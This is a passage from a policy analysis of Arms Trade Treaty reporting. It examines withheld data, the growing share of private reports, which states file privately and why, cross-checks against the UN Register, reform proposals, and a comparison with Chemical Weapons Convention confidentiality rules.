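There is a reasonable argument for a fixed rule, though. If Sweden published most of its missile numbers and withheld a few, each gap would suggest that the buyer had something to hide. When Sweden withholds them all, readers can't infer anything about a particular sale from a missing number. The rule also hides harmless figures, but I think that is acceptable when only one number is missing and the row still names the buyer. A rule that removed the whole row would be much harder to defend.

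Costa and Holtom want more states, including those that aggregate their data, to explain themselves in the Working Group as Sweden did. An explanation would help readers tell a deliberate policy from poor record-keeping, though it would not supply the missing figures.

### Flagged and unflagged gaps

A gap is flagged if the report discloses it, through a ticked box or a written comment. Suppose the exporter of the 24 armoured vehicles also sold ten to a third country and reported only that sale. Without a flag, a reader would put its exports for the year at ten, when the real figure is 34. If the government notes that it has left out some armoured vehicles, the reader knows the total is more than ten and can ask about the rest.

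If a report does not flag missing data, readers may mistake the gap for an absence of trade. The United Kingdom reported no arms imports for 2015 to 2021, although one analysis ranked it the world's tenth-largest importer of small arms by value. It first included imports of major weapons in its report for 2022 and imports of small arms in its report for 2024.

Governments have little incentive to disclose that they have withheld data, because doing so invites criticism. Pytlak could challenge Sweden in 2017 because Sweden's omissions were visible. A government that omits the same data without saying so may face no questions.

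Whether a state flags withheld information is also a poor guide to how much it withholds. Romania ticked "yes" for 2024 and is therefore among the 15 states that acknowledged withholding information, yet it broke down many of its small arms exports by both buyer and country of origin. Iceland is not among the 15 because it flagged nothing, although it named no buyers.

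## Reports closed to the public

Governments kept 8% of their annual reports for 2015 confidential, and 35% of those for 2020. The share has since stayed between 30% and 34%. Many states also file no report, and the public can read fewer than half of the reports due for 2024.

### How a state files privately

A government files privately by ticking "no" beside the line on public availability. The line has only "yes" and "no" boxes, with no space for a reason. It appears on the forms for nil reports as well as those for exports and imports, so an outsider who learns that Barbados filed privately cannot tell whether it bought rifles that year or bought nothing.

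If a state ticks the box to close its report to the public, the form goes on a restricted area of the treaty's website, according to the ATT Secretariat's explanatory note. Alexandra Marksteiner of the ATT Monitor, a research project that assesses the reports every year, said at a press briefing that only other States Parties can open the private reports (United Nations, *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report*, 2026).

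According to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting, the restricted area also hosts the online reporting tool and a platform for exchanges among States Parties, signatories and the treaty's office holders, though nobody has yet used the platform that way. If signatories start to use it, the Secretariat will have to keep their access separate from the reports. Otherwise the United States, which signed the treaty but never joined, could read reports meant only for States Parties.

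The public can find out that a private report exists, but not what is in it. Stohl and Bramlett used the Secretariat's website and correspondence with its staff to list the states that filed privately for 2024. Still, it is easy to mistake a private report for a missing one. At the Monitor's launch, a map showed Brazil and China in the same dark grey as states that had filed nothing, and a journalist asked whether the two countries usually fail to report. Marksteiner answered that both had reported, but not publicly. They had therefore met their reporting obligation, while 35 other states still had not done so for 2024 by late August 2026.

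A state can change its practice the next year by ticking the other box. The note on the box gives no procedure for changing the status of a report already filed, but since the tick is an instruction to the Secretariat, a government could presumably send a new instruction. That would be enough to open a closed report, but if a government closed a public one, anyone who had already downloaded it would still have a copy.

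### The Secretariat's figures

Nijs presented the latest figures to the Conference of States Parties in August 2026. The last two columns of the table are calculations from his numbers. For 2015, for example, states filed 53 of the 61 reports due and kept about four of those filed (8%) private, leaving 49 public reports, or 80% of those due.

| Year of transfers | Reports due | Due reports filed | Share filed | Share of filed reports kept private | Public reports (approx.) | Share of due reports the public can read |
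|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 53 | 87% | 8% | 49 | 80% |
| 2016 | 75 | 59 | 79% | 12% | 52 | 69% |
| 2017 | 89 | 67 | 75% | 15% | 57 | 64% |
| 2018 | 92 | 72 | 78% | 22% | 56 | 61% |
| 2019 | 97 | 75 | 77% | 29% | 53 | 55% |
| 2020 | 105 | 79 | 75% | 35% | 51 | 49% |
| 2021 | 110 | 80 | 73% | 34% | 53 | 48% |
| 2022 | 110 | 80 | 73% | 33% | 54 | 49% |
| 2023 | 112 | 81 | 72% | 30% | 57 | 51% |
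| 2024 | 113 | 78 | 69% | 31% | 54 | 48% |
| 2025 (so far) | 115 | 70 | 61% | 30% | 49 | 43% |

The share of reports kept private more than quadrupled in five years and then stopped rising. The number of private reports peaked at about 28 for 2020 and was about 24 for 2024.

Private reporting has not risen consistently since 2020, though some recent accounts still give the impression of a rise. In January 2026 Wilton Park described "a consistent trend toward private reporting", which fits only the years up to 2020. In July 2026 the chair of the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting noted a "renewed rise", when the Secretariat's figures showed that 28% of reports for 2023 and 31% for 2024 were private. By August, overdue reports had raised the 2023 figure to 30%, and each year had about 24 private reports.

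Early counts can greatly overstate the share of reports closed to the public. An ATT Secretariat document records concern that five of the first six reports for 2021 were open only to States Parties. Now that 80 states have reported for that year, the share is 34%.

### Why other counts differ slightly

Stohl and Bramlett put the share of 2015 reports kept private at 7%, while the Secretariat puts it at 8%. The figures probably differ because five states, including Switzerland and Paraguay, filed reports for 2015 before they had to. The four private reports make up 8% of the 53 that were due and filed, but 7% of all 58 filed.

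The gap is wider for 2023, for which Stohl and Bramlett give 26%. They count Finland's report separately, as a "hybrid", because Finland published its exports but kept its imports private. They also stopped counting on 5 October 2025, and more private reports for 2023 arrived after that.

Timing also explains why Costa and Holtom count 24 private reports for 2024 and Stohl and Bramlett count 22. Costa and Holtom's data run to February 2026. States had filed 72 reports for 2024 by early October 2025, and Nijs counted 77 in March 2026, so two of the five additional reports were probably private.

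Sources also differ on how many states have filed privately at least once, and this difference is harder to explain. The Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025), a factsheet with data to August 2025, counts 42, while Costa and Holtom, writing later, count 40. A cumulative total should not fall over time. It could fall if two states had since made their old reports public and Costa and Holtom counted only states whose reports are still restricted, but the two sources may instead have classified some reports differently.

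Late reports will keep changing these figures. Between March and August 2026, the Bahamas, Samoa and Seychelles filed a total of eleven overdue reports for years from 2017 to 2024. The changes in the Secretariat's percentages imply that nine of the eleven were private. That fits the record of the Bahamas and Seychelles, which had filed no public reports by October 2025.

### How much the public can read

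The number of public reports has stayed between about 49 and 57 every year, while the number of reports due has almost doubled as more states have joined the treaty.

The public can read 48% of the reports due for 2024, down from 80% for 2015. Private filing and missing reports contributed about equally to the fall. If states had kept only 8% of the reports they filed for 2024 private, as they did for 2015, the public could read about 64% of those due. If they had instead filed 87% of the reports due, also the 2015 rate, but kept the current share private, the public could read about 60%.

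Private filing withholds a report only from the public, while failure to file also leaves other governments without one. When Latvia files privately, Estonia can still read the report. Estonia had filed nothing for 2024 by October 2025, so neither Latvia nor the public had an Estonian report to read. Persuading every non-reporting state to file privately would considerably improve what governments know about each other, but it would not help researchers.

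Nijs's figures show the submission rate falling from 87% for 2015 reports to 61% for 2025 reports, but states have had ten years to file the first set and three months to file the second. A fairer comparison uses the rate at the first conference after each deadline. On that measure, the 61% for 2025 is higher than the rate for most earlier years, including 2017 (54%), 2021 (57%) and 2023 (57%), but lower than the 64% for 2024.

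The treaty's membership has also changed. The Secretariat told the Working Group in March 2026 that the submission rate for 2024 would be 83% if only the 61 states that owed a report for 2015 were counted. States that joined later must therefore have filed only about half of the reports they owed. The original members' rate has fallen a little since 2015, but most of the overall decline comes from newer members, many of which have no established system for controlling arms transfers.

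The public can now read 43% of the reports due for 2025, and that share will almost certainly rise as more reports arrive. The submission rate for 2024 rose from 64% to 69% in the year after the 2025 conference, and the rate for 2021 has risen from 57% to 73% since the 2022 conference. If states eventually file 69% of the reports due for 2025 and keep 30% of those private, the public will be able to read 48%, the same as for 2024. If the late reports are mostly private, like the eleven that arrived in 2026, the share will hardly change. The 43% figure is not evidence that secrecy suddenly increased in 2025.

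Public reports are not always informative. The Monitor applies five tests. A report must be public, break down the weapons by type, name the trading partners, state whether the transfers were authorised or actual, and give numbers or values. According to Marksteiner, only 26 states, or 23% of those due to report, met all five for 2024. About half of the public reports therefore failed at least one test.

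Marksteiner also said that only a third of states had fully complied for 2024 under the Monitor's standard, which requires a report to be both public and on time. The treaty clearly requires states to meet the deadline, but governments disagree about whether Article 13.3 requires publication, so the compliance figure depends partly on how the Monitor interprets the treaty.

### Which states file privately

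Stohl and Bramlett list 22 states that had filed privately for 2024 by October 2025. Their histories vary a great deal.

| Reporting history | States that filed privately for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Every report private | Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados, Brazil, China, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Nigeria, Palestine, Philippines, Seychelles |
| First report, filed privately | Bahamas |
| Usually public, then private | Albania, Croatia, Georgia, Latvia, Lithuania, Mauritius, Paraguay, Senegal |
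| Private except for one public report | Cyprus (public for 2022), Maldives (public for 2021) |
| Private for 2015, public for 2016–2023, private again for 2024 | Slovakia |

The Secretariat's percentage counts these reports equally, although they differ greatly in importance. China is one of the world's largest arms exporters, and Brazil has a substantial arms industry. Barbados and Seychelles trade few weapons, and their private reports may contain almost nothing. The public would probably learn more if China alone published its report than if all the island states on the list did, but China's switch to public reporting would lower the private share for 2024 by only about one percentage point.

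Some states that have kept every report private have had few occasions to reconsider that choice. The Philippines filed its first two reports in 2025, one of them overdue. Guatemala fell behind and then filed several years' reports in a short period.

The Stimson Center grouped the 42 states that had filed privately at least once by August 2025 according to their reporting patterns. Fifteen had filed only private reports. At least seven had moved from consistent public reporting to private reporting, and at least three had moved the other way. The largest group, 17 states, had alternated with no clear pattern. A settled policy of secrecy might explain the 15 states that had filed only privately, but it is a poor explanation for those that alternated.

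Private filing occurs in several regions. Of the 42 states, 13 are in Africa, 12 in Europe, 10 in the Americas and seven in Asia. Costa and Holtom are particularly concerned that more European states now restrict their reports than before. Most European Union members still publish theirs. For 2024, 18 of the 27 had filed publicly by October 2025, five had filed privately (Croatia, Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia), and four had not filed.

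#### Greece, Finland and Paraguay

A country can return to public reporting after years of filing privately, as Greece did. It published its first report, on transfers in 2016, although it did not yet have to file one. Its reports for 2017 to 2022 were private. In 2025 it submitted its 2023 report late and its 2024 report on time, and made both public. Their publication does not automatically make the 2017 to 2022 reports public.

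Finland kept its reports private for a much shorter time. After seven years of public reporting, it filed privately for 2022, then published its exports but not its imports for 2023. It returned to full public reporting for 2024. Few states seem to have used the separate boxes to publish only part of a report. Stohl and Bramlett mark only one hybrid report in ten years of data.

Closing only the import form can be sensible. A country's imports show what its own armed forces are acquiring, while its exports mostly show what other countries' forces are acquiring. A government worried about an enemy counting its missiles could therefore keep its imports private and still let its citizens see where it sends weapons. It is unclear whether this was Finland's reasoning.

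Paraguay moved in the opposite direction, and its change covered more years. It had published its reports for 2015, 2016, 2018 and 2019. In 2025 it filed its 2024 report and four overdue reports, for 2020 to 2023, and kept all five private. The Secretariat's series therefore shows Paraguay closing reports from 2020 onwards, although the government filed them all within about a year. An apparent rise in secrecy in one year can come partly from choices that governments made much later.

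Poor records do not obviously explain Paraguay's choice. In March 2026 it described to the Working Group how its digital systems let officials trace weapons from import to end user, although it has had trouble reconciling some records. Governments that close their reports may still discuss transparency. At the same meeting, Nigeria, which has only filed privately, gave a presentation on reporting to its cabinet and parliament.

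#### The reports for 2025

Nijs gives the private share for 2025 as 30% but does not name the states. That works out at 21 of the 70 reports filed by late August 2026, so the overall level has hardly changed. For 2024, Finland and Greece returned to public reporting, but the total stayed the same because Paraguay and Slovakia switched to private filing. The 2025 total is therefore not enough to establish whether Greece and Finland have continued to publish.

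The Central African Republic and Togo filed their first annual reports in this round, according to Marksteiner. Both had been among the states with the most overdue reports, with eight each by October 2025. She did not say whether the new reports were public.

### The reasons governments give

States have rarely explained why they file privately, according to the Stimson Center's factsheet. It suggests that a change of practice may follow a change in the official who completes the report, or a change in national policy. It also lists four explanations that states gave in a survey by the Stimson Center and SIPRI:

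- they had filed privately by mistake
- they were concerned about releasing information they regarded as sensitive
- they had security concerns
- they had an obligation under a regional, multilateral or international agreement

The factsheet does not say how many states answered or how many gave each explanation, so the four explanations show what some governments say but not which is most common. The Stimson Center's *Taking Stock of ATT Reporting Trends and Challenges* (2022) used a survey of 35 states and follow-up interviews, but its published summary does not mention SIPRI or reasons for private filing. This may be a different survey, so the factsheet's sample may not have been 35 states.

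A state could plausibly have closed its report by mistake, partly because the question on the form has been reversed. In a draft revision from 2020, the ATT Secretariat replaced the old wording, that the report "is available only to States Parties", with the current wording, that it "may be made publicly available". Ticking "yes" closed the report on the old form but opens it on the new one, so an official who copied "no" from an old public report into the new form would have made the new report private without meaning to.

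The change cannot explain the whole increase, most of which came before the new template appeared in 2021. But by Nijs's count, four of the 70 reports for 2025 still used the old 2016 template. Mistakes would also help to explain why 17 states alternate, especially where a different official fills in the form each year. They are a weaker explanation for a large exporter that has made the same choice every time.

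**Obligations under other agreements.** The factsheet does not name any agreement. European Union membership cannot by itself require private filing, because most members file publicly. A general West African rule also seems unlikely, since Benin and Sierra Leone published their reports for 2024 while Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Senegal did not. A narrower agreement is more plausible, such as one in which a supplier requires the buyer to keep a missile purchase confidential. That would justify withholding the purchase, but not necessarily the rest of the report.

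A government can protect sensitive security information without closing its whole report, because Article 13.3 lets it withhold a sensitive number and publish everything else. A country with very little trade still has a reasonable argument for closing the report. If it imports weapons twice a year and both purchases are sensitive, removing them leaves the report empty, while closing it at least lets other governments see the figures. This argument does not apply to China, which could withhold some transfers and still publish many others. The sensitivity argument also looks weak for the 19 states that, by the Stimson Center's count, published a UN Register report for a year in which their treaty report was private.

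A private report is also hidden only from readers outside the treaty. Private filing still makes some sense for Latvia and Lithuania, which border Russia. Russia never signed the treaty, and filing privately keeps the two countries' figures off a website that Russian officials can read. Their governments do have to trust more than a hundred others not to pass the information on.

Confidential filing for national security makes less sense when the likely adversary is also a State Party. The Philippines and China have a long-running dispute over the South China Sea, and both file privately. Each government can read the other's report, but Filipino journalists cannot read either one. To hide its missile purchases from China, the Philippines would have to leave them out of its report.

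## What secrecy costs and what other sources recover

A private report keeps information from the public, while a withheld entry also keeps it from other governments. Some of the missing information appears elsewhere, usually in the trading partner's report or in the UN Register, but information about the sales a government most wants to hide is the hardest to recover.

### What each reader loses

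When a government files privately, the public loses the quantities and any further details in the report. Many public reports include details beyond those requested in the Working Group's guidance. Stohl and Bramlett show that, in their reports for 2024, Panama named the users of some of the small arms it imported, Switzerland described the purpose of the armoured vehicles it exported, and Mexico gave the make, model and calibre of its small arms exports. These details help readers judge a sale, since a rifle for a sports shooter is less concerning than the same rifle for a police force that fires on protesters.

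A private report also makes it harder to check other countries' reports. The public can read about 48% of the reports due for 2024. If two States Parties trade arms and each has a 48% chance of having published, there is a 73% chance that at least one report is public but only a 23% chance that both are. At the 80% rate for 2015, those chances would be 96% and 64%. The public may be able to find a transfer from one report but needs both to confirm it, so its ability to check reports has fallen much further than its ability to find transfers. These estimates are rough because they treat large and small traders alike and assume every public report is complete.

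A state that files privately also misses out on an ATT Monitor country profile, which lists good practices and possible improvements. The Monitor publishes these profiles only for states that report publicly, according to Control Arms' *Agenda Item 6* (2026), a statement to the August conference. Wilton Park says private reporting also makes it difficult to understand how states behave in the arms trade, or to show what the treaty has achieved.

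Bromund (2017), in *A Failing Reporting Card for the Arms Trade Treaty*, called secret reports irrelevant to transparency. Bromund, a critic of the treaty at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, was right about public transparency but ignored the other governments that can read these reports. He made a better point about withheld entries. Six of the 47 reports then filed for 2016 acknowledged leaving out sensitive information, and he was more troubled by the 41 that did not. A government reading one of those 41 cannot tell whether it is complete.

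Withheld entries can affect other governments' licensing decisions. Suppose an official is deciding whether to let a company sell 2,000 rifles to a country with a small army. If another country has just supplied 10,000, the army probably does not need the new rifles, and some are more likely to end up on the black market. If the supplying country withheld that sale from its annual report, the official cannot learn about it there, even with access to private reports.

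Governments have other sources, including embassies, intelligence services and the treaty's Diversion Information Exchange Forum, where they discuss cases of arms reaching unauthorised users. Journalists and researchers cannot use any of these.

It is harder to establish how much governments use each other's private reports. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) gives no example of a government doing so. States have never used the exchange platform on the same restricted part of the treaty's website, and most of the 20 that answered a Secretariat survey attributed this to a lack of awareness. This is weak evidence that the reports go unused, because officials can read a report without discussing it, and a ministry would rarely announce that a private report had changed its decision on a licence.

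### Finding the other side of a transfer

Every international arms transfer has an exporter and an importer, so information that one government leaves out may appear in the other's report of the same transfer, called a counterpart report. A counterpart report can also reveal information about a third country. If an exporter reports sending a total of 24 armoured vehicles to Countries A and B without a breakdown, and A reports importing 18 of them, B must have received six.

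Poland left its imports of major weapons out of its public report for 2024, although it was receiving tanks from South Korea that year under a contract signed in 2022. South Korea's public report for 2024 includes major weapons, but Stohl and Bramlett list South Korea among the four states that report only authorised exports of them. If South Korea licensed the tanks in 2022, they would belong in its report for that year. A reader could then learn that South Korea had approved the sale, and perhaps its total size, but not how many tanks reached Poland in 2024.

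Several other things can go wrong:

| Problem | Example from 2024 | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| The partner publishes nothing under the treaty | The United States is not a State Party, and China files privately | There is no public counterpart report |
| The two governments count different events | Germany's small arms exports are licences, which set maximum quantities and can last more than a year | The exporter's figure can be larger than the importer's |
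| The partner merges its entries | Norway sent several major weapons exports to "multiple states" | The total cannot be divided among the buyers |
| The importer does not name the supplier | Costa Rica, Guyana, Iceland, Mexico and Panama named none | The import could have come from anywhere |
| The categories differ | Japan listed its small arms trade by customs code | The reader must convert one system into the other |
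| The seller did not make the weapon | Only four of 22 exporters of major weapons named a country of origin | The buyer may list the manufacturing country instead of the seller |
| Both sides want secrecy | Belgium did not publish the number of missiles it sent to Ukraine | Ukraine has even more reason to hide the number |

The difference between licences and deliveries affects a large share of reports. Of the 22 states that publicly reported major weapons exports for 2024, 12 counted only deliveries, as did 16 of the 23 that reported imports. If these exporters and importers were paired at random, both would count only deliveries in 38% of cases, or about 30% for small arms and light weapons. Even when both count deliveries, a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can appear in different years' reports. A mismatch between two reports therefore does not prove that either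 government withheld anything.

Matching may be getting easier. According to Control Arms, more states broke down their transfers by specific weapon type for 2024 than for 2023, and more separated authorisations from deliveries. But the method will always work better for routine sales between governments than for sales that the seller and buyer have agreed to keep secret.

National reports are another source. France had not filed its treaty report for 2024 by October 2025, but it gives its parliament an annual report on arms exports. Norway does the same in a white paper, which parliament examines in public hearings. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting notes that both countries' documents cover refused licences, for which the treaty's template has no column. For a country like Norway, the national report may therefore be more useful than the treaty report. But many countries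 have nothing comparable. Transparency International's defence programme told the same Working Group that reporting to parliaments is often too secretive and gives too little detail on actual transfers.

### What ten states published in the UN Register

Stohl and Bramlett found in October 2025 that 10 of the 22 states that filed private treaty reports for 2024 had also published a report for that year in the UN Register. The other 12 had not, including Palestine, which does not report to the Register because it is not a full UN member.

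The treaty report must cover exports and imports in all eight categories. The Register reports of the ten states often covered less:

| State | Published in the Register for 2024 | Not covered there |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | Imports of major weapons, small arms and light weapons | Exports |
| Brazil | Exports of major weapons and small arms; imports of major weapons, small arms and light weapons | Exports of light weapons |
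| China | Exports of major weapons | All imports; exports of small arms and light weapons |
| Cyprus | A "nil" report for exports and imports | Possibly small arms and light weapons |
| Latvia | Imports of small arms and light weapons | Exports; imports of major weapons |
| Lithuania | Imports of major weapons; exports and imports of small arms and light weapons | Exports of major weapons |
| Mauritius | Imports of small arms and light weapons | Exports; imports of major weapons |
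| Paraguay | Imports of small arms | Exports; imports of major weapons and light weapons |
| Senegal | Imports of major weapons, small arms and light weapons | Exports |
| Slovakia | Exports and imports of major weapons, small arms and light weapons | Nothing, at the level of categories |

An entry in the last column may mean only that the state had no such trade. Mauritius, for example, probably has few arms exports to report. But China is a large exporter, and its Register report contains nothing on small arms, which only the treaty requires it to report. A researcher can start with the Register to find out where China sent tanks, but has to rely on other countries' import reports for rifles.

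Brazil's Register report covers nearly everything its treaty report should, and Slovakia's covers all the required categories. Their private treaty reports may contain extra details, such as the value of a shipment. But Slovakia almost certainly did not make its treaty report private to hide that it trades in a certain kind of weapon.

Some of this information may be published almost automatically, because a state can let the UN's disarmament office use its treaty report for the Register. An official can therefore use one form to keep the treaty report private and send much of its content to a public database. Stohl and Bramlett suggest that the treaty's Secretariat and the UN office study why states treat the two systems differently, and ask whether some want to keep their small arms exports private. That motive could explain China's choice but not Slovakia's, since Slovakia published its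 small arms exports.

About 95% of the states that have ever filed privately have published transfer data somewhere. This offers limited reassurance, because one public report from any year is enough to count. The Maldives, for example, has published only one of its treaty reports, and Paraguay's public report for 2015 does not show what Paraguay bought in 2023.

### Whether secrecy keeps states reporting

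The main argument for private reports is that some governments would otherwise stay out of the treaty or stop reporting. Wilton Park notes that worries about national security and political sensitivities affect some states' ability to submit reports. A private report lets such a government meet its obligation, and other governments still get the information. China joined the treaty in 2020 and has only filed privately. If it would have stayed out without that option, then private filing has given other governments both China's reports and its commitment to the treaty's export rules.

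Paraguay gives this argument some support, since it filed all four of its overdue reports privately in 2025. Officials may have found it easier to clear the backlog because the public would not see the reports. But it is equally possible that one official filled in all four forms and ticked the box for private filing on each.

Critics can point first to the Register, where ten governments voluntarily published at least some of the information they supposedly need to keep secret in order to report. This is good evidence against the argument in Slovakia's case and fairly good evidence in Brazil's. It is much weaker for China, which may be willing to publish its tank exports only because it can keep its imports and small arms exports private.

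Some governments filed privately by mistake, so the option of secrecy cannot have persuaded them to report. It is unclear how many did this, and mistakes might account for half of the private reports or only a few.

Critics also note that the submission rate has fallen even though states can file privately. The decline alone shows only that private filing does not get every state to report. Most of the decline comes from newer members, and the rate might have fallen further without private filing.

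By October 2025, Estonia, Lebanon, Moldova, San Marino and Suriname had published Register reports for 2024 but had not filed the treaty report, publicly or privately. Lebanon and San Marino had never filed one. Fear of publicity is unlikely to be the reason, because these states could have filed privately and chose to publish elsewhere. For many of the other states that did not file, a lack of staff and records probably matters more. Stohl and Bramlett found that 26 of the 41 states without a 2024 report were among the world's least developed countries, small island developing states or both.

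The filing record doesn't show what would happen if the treaty abolished private reports, because it only covers what states do when they can choose secrecy. Greece and Finland returned to public reporting for 2024, so neither needed permanent secrecy to keep filing, but the private option may have kept them reporting in the meantime. It is even harder to judge whether states joined because of the option, since governments rarely explain which single feature of a treaty persuaded them.

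The option to file confidentially probably matters to a few governments, most plausibly China, but much less to most of the 22 states that used it for 2024. That is a reason to keep the option while trying to reduce its routine or accidental use, and the main reform proposals take this approach.

### Four ways to reduce the loss

Stohl and Bramlett recommend that governments publish their reports and withhold only sensitive details, instead of keeping the whole report confidential. If Latvia withheld the number of missiles it bought but published the rest of its report, readers could see its other trade and would know that a number was missing.

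However, a ministry that puts every figure in a private report might remove some before publishing it, and then other governments would not see those figures either. A state could avoid this by preparing a full version for States Parties and a shorter one for the public. The ten states in the table above already do something similar by filing privately under the treaty and publicly in the Register. A shorter public version of the treaty report would be more useful to readers than the Register filing, because it could include small arms and mark what was missing.

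Stohl and Bramlett also want governments to review their old reports regularly to confirm that each is correctly marked as public or private. This would take little effort and would not force any government to disclose anything. The Secretariat could help by sending each state a yearly list of its private reports and asking whether they are still correctly marked.

This check would also provide evidence about the participation argument. A government that made its reports public as soon as it was asked had not needed secrecy to file them. If a government confirmed that its reports should stay private, researchers could at least rule out that it had marked them private by mistake. The Secretariat could publish the number of states that gave each answer without naming them.

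Stohl and Bramlett also propose that the Secretariat combine the data from private reports and publish the totals without naming the states. The public could then see roughly how much trade the private reports cover. But so few states file privately, and they differ so much in size, that the totals may not be anonymous.

Suppose private filers together exported 500 missiles in one year. If China's Register report showed 480 and Brazil's showed 15, anyone could work out that the remaining private filers exported five. Only a few of them export missiles, so it might not be hard to guess which one did. National statistical offices face the same problem with business data and commonly suppress a total if it has too few contributors or one contributor dominates it. Under such a rule, the Secretariat might have to suppress most totals for major weapons exports.

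Totals for small arms imports would be safer, because many of the states that file confidentially import them. The totals would still combine pistols for police with machine guns for soldiers unless the Secretariat broke them down by type, and then fewer states would contribute to each figure. The totals would mainly show how much trade the public cannot see. They would not identify the buyer and seller, so they could not help anyone judge whether a particular export was too risky.

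Costa and Holtom want more governments to explain to the Working Group why they withhold or merge data, as Sweden did. Governments could also explain there why they file reports privately. A state could say that a supplier required confidentiality, or that its law prohibits publication, without revealing any transfer. These explanations would help distinguish deliberate policies from mistakes and poor records.

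Recent meetings give little reason to expect many states to volunteer explanations for filing privately. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting met once in the 2025–2026 cycle, in March, and recorded that no delegation proposed a new initiative to promote reporting or suggested a topic for the following year. States would be more likely to explain if the chair asked every state that files privately the same short question.

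The check on privacy settings seems the best of the four proposals to start with. It takes little effort, leaves the decision with each government, and would show how much the other three are needed. Case-by-case withholding would give the public the most information, but it would require ministries to do more work each year.

### The August 2026 conference and the planned strategy

The Conference of States Parties adopted none of these four proposals when it met in Geneva from 24 to 28 August 2026. The ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026) lists ten points on transparency and reporting. The conference told states to submit overdue reports, update their initial reports and use the available assistance, but it did not ask them to publish their annual reports or explain why they restrict access.

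At a preparatory meeting in May, some delegates raised concerns about what they described as an increasing number of restricted reports, although by the Secretariat's figures the share has been roughly flat since 2020. Control Arms (2026) argued in its guide for delegates that private reporting works against the treaty's transparency objective, and called for complete, public reports with details of each transfer. But the Working Group's recommendations did not address the subject, and the conference adopted them with almost no changes.

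A conference decision could put more material out of public view. The Working Group's chair had suggested a page where states could share their reports to cabinet or parliament, either inside or outside the restricted part of the website. The conference asked the Secretariat to examine only the restricted option, which would be open to States Parties and signatories. Norway could still publish its white paper at home, but a researcher would have to search each country's own website for such documents.

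Two other decisions might help indirectly. The conference supported a small "sounding board" group that will give the Secretariat technical advice on its reporting tools, and Control Arms says the ATT Monitor hopes to take part. The Secretariat also has EU funding to make the reporting templates clearer. It may change their format but not their content, so it should still be able to add a clearer explanation next to the question on public availability.

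In the Secretariat's survey, at least half of the respondents said they would be more likely to use the online reporting tool if it filled in fields from the previous year's report. That would save work, but if the redesigned tool also copied the privacy setting, one mistaken "no" could keep a state's reports closed for years. The tool should leave that field blank or ask the official to confirm the old answer. Almost all respondents also wanted pop-up notes with the official guidance. A note at the privacy setting could explain that a state can publish its report and still withhold sensitive details.

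The next opportunity for a broader decision is the treaty's first five-year strategy, which the conference plans to consider in August 2027. The ATT Extended Bureau's *Proposed Draft Elements for a Five-Year Strategy for the ATT* (2026), a paper from the treaty's office-holders, lists "promoting public and detailed reporting where appropriate" as a possible objective. It describes its objectives as illustrative and non-binding, and "where appropriate" would let each government decide for itself whether to publish. The conference took note of a revised version of the paper and asked its next president, from the United Kingdom, to lead the drafting of the strategy.

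The objective on public reporting may be dropped during drafting. Saferworld's *Follow-up after informal ATT strategy consultation* (2026), a comment by a peacebuilding organisation, criticised the draft elements as a very broad list without clear priorities. Several governments also asked for a manageable number of goals. A shorter strategy would be easier to carry out, but public reporting would compete for a place in it with export risk assessments, preventing diversion and other subjects that many delegations consider more important.

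States Parties will choose the priorities by consensus, so China and the other governments that file privately will have a say in whether the strategy promotes public reporting. A commitment to check privacy settings would be easier for them to accept than a target for the share of public reports. The ATT Extended Bureau states that the strategy will not create new legal obligations, so even an ambitious version would leave each government free to keep its report private.

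## Treaties that keep declarations secret but still check them

Nobody has the right to check an Arms Trade Treaty report against the government's own records, whether the report is public or private. Under the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear material, the public sees far less of what states declare, but inspectors can visit sites and compare them with the declarations. Treaty designers can therefore decide separately what to withhold from the public and what to withhold from inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention, whose reporting system is the closest to the Arms Trade Treaty's, has no inspectors either.

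### Classified declarations on chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare any chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and industrial sites that handle certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check these declarations. DESNZ, the department that runs the system in the UK, notes that most declared industrial sites are eligible for inspection. Many of these sites belong to companies with trade secrets, so the convention needed rules to protect those secrets during inspections.

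Those rules are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. It has the same legal force as the convention's articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

A state can designate any information it supplies about itself as confidential. It then chooses one of three levels, which the OPCW (2017) defines in its confidentiality policy:

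| Level | Possible effect of a leak | Examples besides declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Harm to the interests of a state or company, or to the convention | General reports on verification; routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes; inspection reports |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples from inspected sites; lists of customers with the quantity sold to each |

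A state's annual declaration can go in any of the three levels, depending on how sensitive the state considers it.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors who need a list of customers and quantities can read it at the factory, and the company may keep it locked up there. Such a list closely resembles what an arms-exporting state puts in its annual report.

The classification determines how people must handle a document, but not who is entitled to see it. The annex requires the OPCW to give other States Parties the initial and annual declarations routinely, because those states need the declarations to be assured that everyone is complying. A government cannot block this by choosing the highest classification, and the policy forbids it to use confidentiality to conceal a violation. Governments that receive a declaration must protect it about as well as their own comparable secrets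 and, if asked, explain how they do so.

A chemical declaration reaches much the same readers as a private arms report. But a state that exports arms can leave sensitive entries out of its report, while a state that handles a declarable chemical has to declare it.

Access is narrower within the OPCW itself. Employees see confidential information only if their work requires it, and the organisation records each time they consult it. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance for information about its sites. Staff also sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it.

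The OPCW can publish general information about how the Chemical Weapons Convention is working, but it normally needs a state's consent to publish anything about that state. A researcher who wants to know what one country declared will therefore usually have to ask that country. Information stays classified indefinitely unless the state that supplied it sets a time limit, and the OPCW cannot declassify it without that state's written permission. Even declassified information needs separate approval before release.

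### Managed access

Secrets are harder to protect once inspectors are inside a building. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a "challenge" inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or undeclared. That site could be a military base with secrets unrelated to chemicals.

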